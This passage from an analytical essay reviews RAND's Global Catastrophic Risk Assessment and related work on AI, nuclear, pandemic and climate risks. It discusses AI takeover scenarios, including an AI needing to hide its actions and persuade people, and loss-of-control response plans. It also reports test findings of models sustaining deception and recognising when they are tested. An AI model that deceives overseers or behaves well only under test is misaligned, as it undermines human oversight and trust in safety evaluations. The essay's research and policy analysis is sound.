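4. The retaliation starts a real nuclear war.

AI could also tempt a government into a deliberate first strike if that government believed its sensors and software could find and destroy all of the enemy's weapons. The amplifier view fits these cases well because the weapons already exist and a person still decides to use them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, but that AI makes a war started by humans more likely through arms racing and miscalculation, among other things.

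Neither account estimates how much more likely. Since nobody has a reliable probability for nuclear war without AI, the result is uncertain twice over.

Researchers have estimated how much AI could amplify biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The increase would mean 12,000 more expected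 deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Both estimates support the idea that AI could multiply an existing risk several times. But they are conditional judgements, and the harms are smaller than those the Act is about. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause a hundredth of the 10 million deaths that Willis and colleagues use as one threshold for a global catastrophe.

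The view that AI amplifies other hazards gets vaguer for slower-moving risks. Faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012, and Willis and colleagues imagine larger failures in markets, power grids and elections. They argue that whether these failures became global catastrophes would depend on how weak and interconnected the affected systems were. On the environment, they judge AI about as likely as humans to cause a global catastrophe, a likelihood that "seems high as it is". This is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that there is too little evidence to suggest that AI's effects on other hazards would lead to global catastrophe within the period they studied.

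### Human disempowerment

Willis and colleagues give about a page to the possibility of AI taking control from humanity. In this scenario, a system becomes far more capable than people, by design or by improving itself, and pursues harmful goals by taking power and resources from them. They call the likelihood over 100 years unknowable and find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years.

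The support for the 30-year claim is thin. The RAND assessment cites one work on AI consciousness and another on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are an artifact of how those abilities are measured. But a system needn't be conscious to pursue a goal, and gradual progress can reach the same level as sudden progress. A lack of evidence that something could happen also doesn't show that it couldn't.

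They have a better argument when they ask how a highly capable AI would cause a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, addressed a version of that question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team looked for ways AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone if AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

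An AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going without people. Vermeer thinks this would be immensely difficult but plausible. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because the danger is highly uncertain and people value the benefits.

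These scenarios only partly fit the amplifier view. The AI uses familiar hazards as its means, but it also supplies the intention, whereas in the nuclear example it only misleads a person. A takeover fits even less well, because there is no earlier risk of machines seizing control for AI to amplify. Willis and colleagues list the disempowerment of human decision-makers among the slower-moving risks that AI could worsen. That classification makes sense when people gradually leave more decisions to software, but not when a system resists them.

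The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that losing control of AI is itself the danger, because an AI that had secured control could take its time finding a way to kill people. If that is right, the decisive step is the AI gaining control, whichever weapon it later uses. The argument assumes that this control would last, and that assumption most needs evidence. But a permanent loss of control could "set back human civilization" in the Act's sense even if nobody died.

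The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes AI as changing the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. The Federation's longer *Converging Risks* also considers AI as a possible threat in its own right, because a powerful system could become an adversary if oversight is weak. If AI only amplifies other risks, governments can concentrate on protecting nuclear command systems, laboratories and power grids, but if it could also act against people, they need ways to control the AI itself.

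### What people could do about it

Willis and colleagues sort the options for AI by their four mitigation dimensions.

| Mitigation dimension | Options for AI |
|---|---|
| Reduce likelihood | Develop safe, secure and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist |
| Disrupt the mechanism | Assess the risk in each context; keep human oversight in high-risk fields; monitor systems after deployment; keep the ability to modify or withdraw them |
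| Reduce severity | No separate options |
| Improve response and recovery | "Not applicable" |

The pause is the most drastic option. Willis and colleagues explain that many people want one because the possible harm is so great and the methods for managing it are so immature. They don't discuss the drawbacks of a pause, who would enforce it or which protocols would need to be in place before it could end.

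The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment justifies "not applicable" by arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover would be impractical. This conflicts with its account of AI as an amplifier. If a false warning from an AI system started a nuclear war, survivors would need the same shelters and seed stocks that the assessment lists for any other nuclear war. Withdrawing a system after it causes harm is also a response, and the table includes it under another heading.

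Emergency planners routinely prepare for events they can't describe in advance. For that reason, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), published three months before the RAND assessment, borrows methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

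Nine months after the study, RAND published a response plan, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It recommends shared criteria for detecting a loss of control, rehearsed procedures for escalating a warning, and containment measures that developers can use quickly. It also finds that there is no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices.

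The entry "not applicable" is most defensible for the worst outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Recovery does not apply in the second case, but people could still invest beforehand in making society harder for an AI to attack. Uncertainty about pathways would have justified "poorly understood". "Not applicable" gives planners no reason to look further, and it is particularly unhelpful to FEMA, which helped commission the study and whose main work is response and recovery.

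### The dispute over probabilities

Willis and colleagues report several surveys despite their doubts about expert estimates. In 2022, the median response among 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The corresponding figures were 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019. They treat these figures as a guide to what researchers think, not as estimates of the risk.

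Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can count small asteroid impacts and use physics to extrapolate to larger ones. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no comparable theory.

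Estimates of the risk therefore rest on judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

A forecaster's good record doesn't resolve the disagreement, because success in predicting ordinary events is little evidence of skill in predicting very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify to the public.

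One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that restrictions would increase the risk, as the essay also claims. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle for a liberal government, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Their preferred policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but may be inadequate if it is high.

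The best argument for using numbers is that they expose assumptions to testing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove, while a prediction of ten times more damage can fail visibly. They break the annual harm from a type of cyberattack into parts:

$$\text{harm}=A\times n\times(p_1p_2\cdots p_k)\times D.$$

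Here $A$ is the number of attackers, $n$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, the $p$ terms are the chances of completing each step, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate these values without AI and then with it, and the difference is AI's contribution. Small improvements at each step can multiply into a larger one overall. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of overall success rises from about 3% to 8%.

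This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since cyberattacks happen often enough to check the forecasts, but it doesn't answer the part about extinction. Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, looking about a year ahead. They acknowledge that data are scarce, that experts may be biased and that the method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover a wider range of harms with methods from nuclear power and aerospace. An engineer can combine the failure rates of a power grid's parts, but AI models don't divide neatly into parts and can fail in new ways. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record their reasons. Bands avoid false precision, but assessors still need some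 basis for choosing one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a deeper difficulty in that nobody can list all the outcomes that need probabilities. It proposes constructing possible catastrophes systematically and only then estimating their losses and likelihood.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes measuring ignorance separately. An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief in the catastrophe is $C$, its plausibility is $1-N$, and the implied probability is $C/(C+N)$. Answers of $C=0.25$, $N=0.75$, $I=0$ and $C=0.001$, $N=0.003$, $I=0.996$ both give a probability of 25%. A policymaker who heard only that figure wouldn't know whether the expert claims to know the odds, as in the first case, or has almost no evidence either way and regards catastrophe as 99.7% plausible, as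 in the second.

Lohn concedes that these figures are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that the results can depend on the rule used to combine experts' answers. Even so, the method suits AI better than a single probability does. Willis and colleagues had good reason not to endorse a figure for AI catastrophe, but they could have rated the strength of the evidence for and against such a catastrophe separately.

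### The evidence since 2024

Evidence that people use AI to cause harm has grown. According to *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* (The Defense Post, 2026), US intelligence agencies warned in their 2026 threat assessment that adversaries were using AI to strengthen their cyber capabilities, military power and global influence. These uses fit well with the view that AI amplifies other threats. But they are evidence about crime, espionage and conflict, and most cyberattacks fall far short of a global catastrophe.

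Tests have also produced more evidence of misbehaviour. Lohn cites one finding that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another that models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The second is directly relevant to the nuclear pathway because it suggests that an AI adviser could push a leader towards escalation. But the simulations were set in a world of two rival powers, modelled on the years around 1960, and they can't show how far a real leader would follow the advice.

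The deception result is relevant to one of Vermeer's four requirements, the ability to hide a plan. It provides little evidence about whether an AI would seek human extinction, gain control of physical systems or survive without people. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

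The 2024 verdict therefore still holds for the likelihood of global catastrophe, on which Lohn found little empirical evidence in May 2026. The complaint about modelling is out of date for cyberattacks and partly out of date for biological attacks, but it remains fair for loss of control. The description of takeover scenarios as "thought exercises" is the most outdated claim, because researchers can now observe some of the behaviour that a takeover would require, though they can't yet estimate a probability from those observations.

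## How the six hazards compare and how the study was received

In the study's last chapter, Willis and colleagues compare the six hazards and explain why they expect the overall risk to keep rising over the next decade. The table gives their judgement about each hazard and the reasons the risk might change.

| Hazard | Expected change | What could raise the risk | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
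| AI | Increasing | More advanced technology | Global agreement on rules; progress in safety |
| Asteroids and comets | Constant or decreasing | Nothing listed | Better detection; some ability to respond |
| Nuclear war | Increasing | Spread of nuclear weapons; conflict between countries that have them | Agreements on developing and controlling weapons |
| Climate change | Increasing | Rising emissions; delayed warming; weak policy; feedbacks | Faster decarbonisation and adaptation; global cooperation |
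| Pandemics | Increasing | Easier bioterrorism; more travel and contact with new pathogens | Better detection, treatments and vaccines |
| Supervolcanoes | Constant | Nothing listed | Better detection and response |

Risk depends on how often an event happens and how well people can prevent or cope with it. Asteroids will keep arriving at the same rate, but the danger may shrink as astronomers find more of them and engineers learn to deflect them. Willis and colleagues expect the pandemic hazard to grow, but vaccines, treatments and indoor air filtering are improving too, and they say it is unclear how much the overall risk is rising.

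Their discussion of other hazards is also more cautious than their table. They call a rise in nuclear risk plausible, and they consider AI too uncertain to judge any change with confidence. They are most confident about climate change, where they expect the total risk to increase because cleaner technology and adaptation will take time to have an effect.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment doesn't explain how its six judgements were combined into one. The overall conclusion is still reasonable, because the two hazards that aren't growing contribute little to the total risk over a few decades. But the Act called for a forecast in numbers as well as words, and this forecast has no numbers, so Congress can't tell from it whether the total risk might rise by a tenth or double.

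### Four drivers of risk

Willis and colleagues name four factors that influence all six hazards: technological change, immature governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards.

Technology makes some catastrophes easier to cause and others easier to prevent. Advances in molecular biology could help someone build a weapon, but they also allow faster warnings and better vaccines. Nuclear technology could spread to more countries or to terrorists, while low-carbon energy lets countries develop with less warming.

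Governance has not kept up with the hazards. Countries lack shared rules for some dangerous uses of AI and biotechnology, have not limited carbon emissions enough, and coordinated poorly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Willis and colleagues base their argument about human development on the greater risk that less developed communities face. The United Nations' 2023 review of its Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as poverty and health, found weak progress on more than half of the targets and stalled or reversed progress on another 30%. Willis and colleagues argue that such failures increase inequality and erode trust in governments, which can lead to conflict, and that conflict raises the risk of nuclear war, biological attack and misuse of AI. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how strongly each step affects the next. Development can also increase risk. They point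 out elsewhere in the chapter that economic growth helps diseases spread by opening up remote areas and letting more people travel.

One disaster can cause another or make it harder to handle. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and a very large asteroid or comet impact might trigger a supereruption.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a severe pandemic has a 10% chance of happening over some period, and that a nuclear war also has a 10% chance, whether or not there is a pandemic. The chance of at least one is $1-0.9\times0.9$, or 19%, and the chance of both is 1%. Now suppose that a pandemic would raise the chance of a later war to 40%. The chance of both rises to 4%, but the chance of at least one is still 19%, because the extra danger arises only after a pandemic has happened. An estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe would not reflect this change, even though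 a society struck twice would find it much harder to recover.

Gradual changes can make a first catastrophe likelier too. As the climate warms, people and animals move, and diseases can reach new places.

### The chart of evidence and extent

To connect the assessment with policy, Willis and colleagues place 13 scenarios on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the best at the bottom.

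Small asteroids are at the lower left because their effects are regional and scientists understand them well. Large asteroids are at the lower right because the evidence is also good but their effects would be global. Unaligned AGI, meaning AGI with goals that conflict with human interests, is at the upper right because its effects would be global and the evidence is weak.

The authors placed the hazards by qualitative judgement, as they acknowledge in the note under the chart, and used no scoring rule. The vertical axis does not measure the amount of research. Their main database search returned 88 papers on catastrophic risk from AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes, but they consider supervolcanoes better understood because eruptions follow natural processes that geologists can study.

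The chart shows scenarios instead of whole hazards, which is useful because one hazard may need several kinds of plans. A supereruption appears twice, once for its local effects and once for its effects on the global atmosphere.

| Region of the chart | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower left: regional, better evidence | Small asteroids; stronger hurricanes; local effects of an eruption | Use existing national emergency plans and test them |
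| Lower right: global, better evidence | Natural pandemics; large asteroids; global effects of an eruption | Plan together with other countries |
| Upper right: global, weaker evidence | Unaligned AGI; crossing of major climate thresholds | Build international agreements and monitoring; test plans against many scenarios |
| Upper left: regional, weaker evidence | None named | No separate advice beyond testing plans against many scenarios |

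The US government could start with the lower left. Willis and colleagues suggest improving NASA's ability to defend against small asteroids, along with evacuation and civil defence. These last two measures would also help after a limited nuclear attack or near an erupting supervolcano.

For the upper half, the authors recommend robust strategies, which work acceptably in many possible futures, over a strategy that works best only if the planners' assumptions are right. They also recommend a portfolio of measures. Some would help with many hazards, such as stored food, which would be valuable after a nuclear war, a supereruption or a large impact because all three could ruin harvests. Others, such as a spacecraft for deflecting asteroids, would help with only one. The authors want communities to have a say in the decisions, because they will judge these measures by different values, and want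 planners to consider who would bear the consequences.

The chart combines several kinds of knowledge on one axis, which weakens it. Scientists understand the damage from a nuclear strike far better than its likelihood, so a single position for nuclear war can't be right for both. The advice also treats the evidence on an eruption's global effects as adequate, although the authors have low confidence in the likely death toll.

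The chart also leaves out likelihood. Natural pandemics and large asteroids are in the same region of the chart, but severe pandemics are far more frequent. The chart can help a government decide what sort of plan to make but is little help in deciding which plan to fund first.

### How prepared people are

Willis and colleagues group their four mitigation dimensions into those that prevent harm (reducing the likelihood of an event and disrupting its mechanism) and those that limit it (reducing severity and improving recovery). The table compares the five hazards other than AI.

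| Hazard | Preventing harm | Limiting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Deflect or break up the object in space (experimental) | Public warnings; evacuation; a more resilient society |
| Supervolcanoes | No credible option | Warnings; evacuation; replacement supplies; untested geoengineering |
| Nuclear war | Lower tensions; fewer and weaker weapons; missile defence; strikes on enemy weapons | Shelters; evacuation; food and medical stocks; continuity of government |
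| Climate change | Lower emissions; carbon removal; experimental geoengineering | Adaptation; expanded disaster response |
| Pandemics | Vaccination; safer laboratories; less disturbance of wild habitats | Preparedness; faster development of treatments; better public communication |

People are much closer to preventing an asteroid impact than a supereruption. NASA has tested one method of deflection, though deflecting a real threat would depend on finding the object while it was still far from Earth. Proposals for preventing supereruptions include draining heat from the magma chamber and releasing magma in a controlled way, but nobody has tried either. Some proposals for limiting the damage are more unusual, such as containing the erupted material with tents in the stratosphere. There is also no organised international effort to watch for supereruptions.

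For nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, many useful measures are known, but getting governments and the public to adopt them is difficult. A vaccine can't stop a pandemic if too many people refuse it, which is why Willis and colleagues include public trust in their advice on preparedness. Measures can also work against each other. Destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons would limit the damage once a war had begun, but a government that expected such a strike would have a reason to fire first. The report's table of options lists these strikes without that warning.

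The RAND assessment also divides the options for managing the risks into technical measures, governance and research, and concludes that AI is the only hazard without technical measures. This is hard to reconcile with its list of options for AI, which includes monitoring AI systems and withdrawing them.

### The five recommendations

Willis and colleagues recommend that the United States and other countries:

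1. Use comprehensive risk assessments, covering more than deaths, in managing these risks.
2. Develop a larger and better coordinated programme of federally funded research.
3. Write plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate.
4. Expand international dialogue and cooperation.
5. Adapt planning to the uncertainties that research can't resolve.

The third recommendation is the most specific, because it lists small asteroids, regional effects of eruptions and climate-related disasters as places to start, and points to existing response frameworks. The fifth calls for scenario planning, games and exercises for AI, extreme climate change and deliberate pandemics, so the third should not be read as advice to wait wherever evidence is poor.

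None of the five recommendations sets a budget or a deadline, proposes a law, or ranks the hazards. The research recommendation is typical. Its first step is to consult widely about what to research, and it doesn't specify how much money is needed or which question is most urgent. The authors point out that they studied risk assessment, not risk management. This explains why the recommendations are general, but DHS and Congress still have to make most of the difficult choices.

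### Pielke's response

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate policy and disasters, called the study "well done". He contrasted it with the US government's National Climate Assessment, which he thought political appointees and activist groups had heavily influenced. He saw RAND's distance from political appointees as a lesson for future assessments.

His main point, that the study does not identify climate change as an existential risk, is accurate. But his conclusion that climate change "is not an existential risk" goes further than the evidence he cites. Willis and colleagues write that only impacts from space and supereruptions are understood well enough to call such catastrophes very unlikely. For the other four hazards, including climate change, they think deep uncertainty prevents a reliable assessment of the potential for global catastrophe or extinction.

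Pielke also describes the risks of climate change as local and regional, not global. The passage he quotes in support covers only what any single mechanism of climate harm might do. Willis and colleagues do regard 2°C of warming as catastrophic only on a local or regional scale, but they think warming above 4°C, though very unlikely, could have catastrophic outcomes. They also place the crossing of major climate thresholds towards the global end of their chart, and they expect climate risk to increase over the next decade, which Pielke doesn't discuss. A hazard can be a global catastrophic risk under the Act without threatening extinction.

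He proposes updating the assessment every year or two, whereas the Act requires a new one only every ten years. The case for this is strong where a hazard changes quickly. Willis and colleagues searched the databases on 11 September 2023, so they missed everything published in the 13 months before the study's release. That gap matters a great deal for AI, though very little for supervolcanoes. Frequent updates on AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with occasional ones on the natural hazards, would meet most of the need at a lower cost.

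Pielke would also add more hazards. In earlier work, he warned that experts focus on familiar dangers and neglect those that arise from a complex, interconnected world or that have little precedent, such as a massive solar storm. A list of six hazards fixed in advance has the same weakness.

### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026 a commission of experts convened by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a much broader comparison. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission modelled how much death and disability the world could avoid between 2025 and 2100. It measured this burden in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. The avoidable burden of each threat is the difference between the best and worst plausible futures.

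The commission identified 17 threats. It said two of them have "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The other 15 include climate change, natural pandemics, air pollution, smoking and low educational attainment. Each has an avoidable burden of more than 1 billion DALYs, about twice the loss from COVID-19. Obesity has the largest, at 23.1 billion. Dockrill cautions against adding the burdens, because the commission calculated each separately and many overlap.

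Both studies treat nuclear war and AI as possible routes to global catastrophe, but their agreement about AI is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that the commission took its extinction probabilities from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The RAND study cites the same tournament (Karger et al.). The commission's figures are also four years old. Anderson contrasts them with an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, although one person's estimate isn't comparable with a group's median.

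The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely to cause extinction this century. Willis and colleagues agree that they are very unlikely but include them because the Act names them. The commission also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. The Act requires a comprehensive list of threats, which would have had to include mirror life.

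The larger difference is in what the studies count. Obesity takes away many years of healthy life, but it kills gradually and would not set back civilisation in the Act's sense. DALYs don't directly measure the collapse of governments or ecosystems, which Willis and colleagues consider alongside deaths.

If extinction killed 8 billion people who had an average of 40 healthy years left, the loss would be roughly 320 billion DALYs. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI extinction a probability of 0.4%, which implies an expected loss of about 1.3 billion DALYs. Its AI experts gave 3%, which implies 9.6 billion. Both losses are smaller than the avoidable burden of obesity. But this calculation includes only people already alive, and counting even a small share of the people who might otherwise live in the future would make the expected loss from AI larger than the burden of obesity.

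The studies may also differ on climate change. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the commission sees climate breakdown as an extinction risk in later centuries. If that summary is right, the commission makes a stronger claim than the RAND study does, though about a time far beyond the 30-year period set by the Act.

The commission's position on updating is closer to Pielke's than to the Act's. It wants a permanent monitor of the threats, and CSIS's podcast *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, which features the commission's co-chair, describes the proposal as a rolling annual review.

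### The rest of the Act

The Act requires the government to prepare for catastrophes as well as assess them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which coordinate federal agencies' work on disasters. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophic incident, working with local governments and charities, and obtaining help from allies. It must also encourage people to prepare so they don't have to rely on government relief, and explain what would happen if several levels of critical infrastructure failed for a long time.

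Under this part of the Act, a catastrophic incident can be much smaller than a global catastrophe, since mass evacuations or severe disruption in one area can be enough to qualify. The annexes therefore best suit the hazards in the lower left of the RAND chart, where existing plans offer a starting point. It is unclear whether DHS has completed the annexes or held the national exercise that the Act also requires.

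HSOAC returned to the subject on 23 November 2026. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026) examines how such incidents differ from other disasters and identifies eight factors that can help emergency managers recognise a potential catastrophe early. It also proposes diagnostic questions and training. None of its five authors worked on the 2024 study, and its opening summary doesn't mention the Act, so any connection with the annexes or the exercise is unconfirmed. The diagnostic questions could still help the officials who have to write the annexes.
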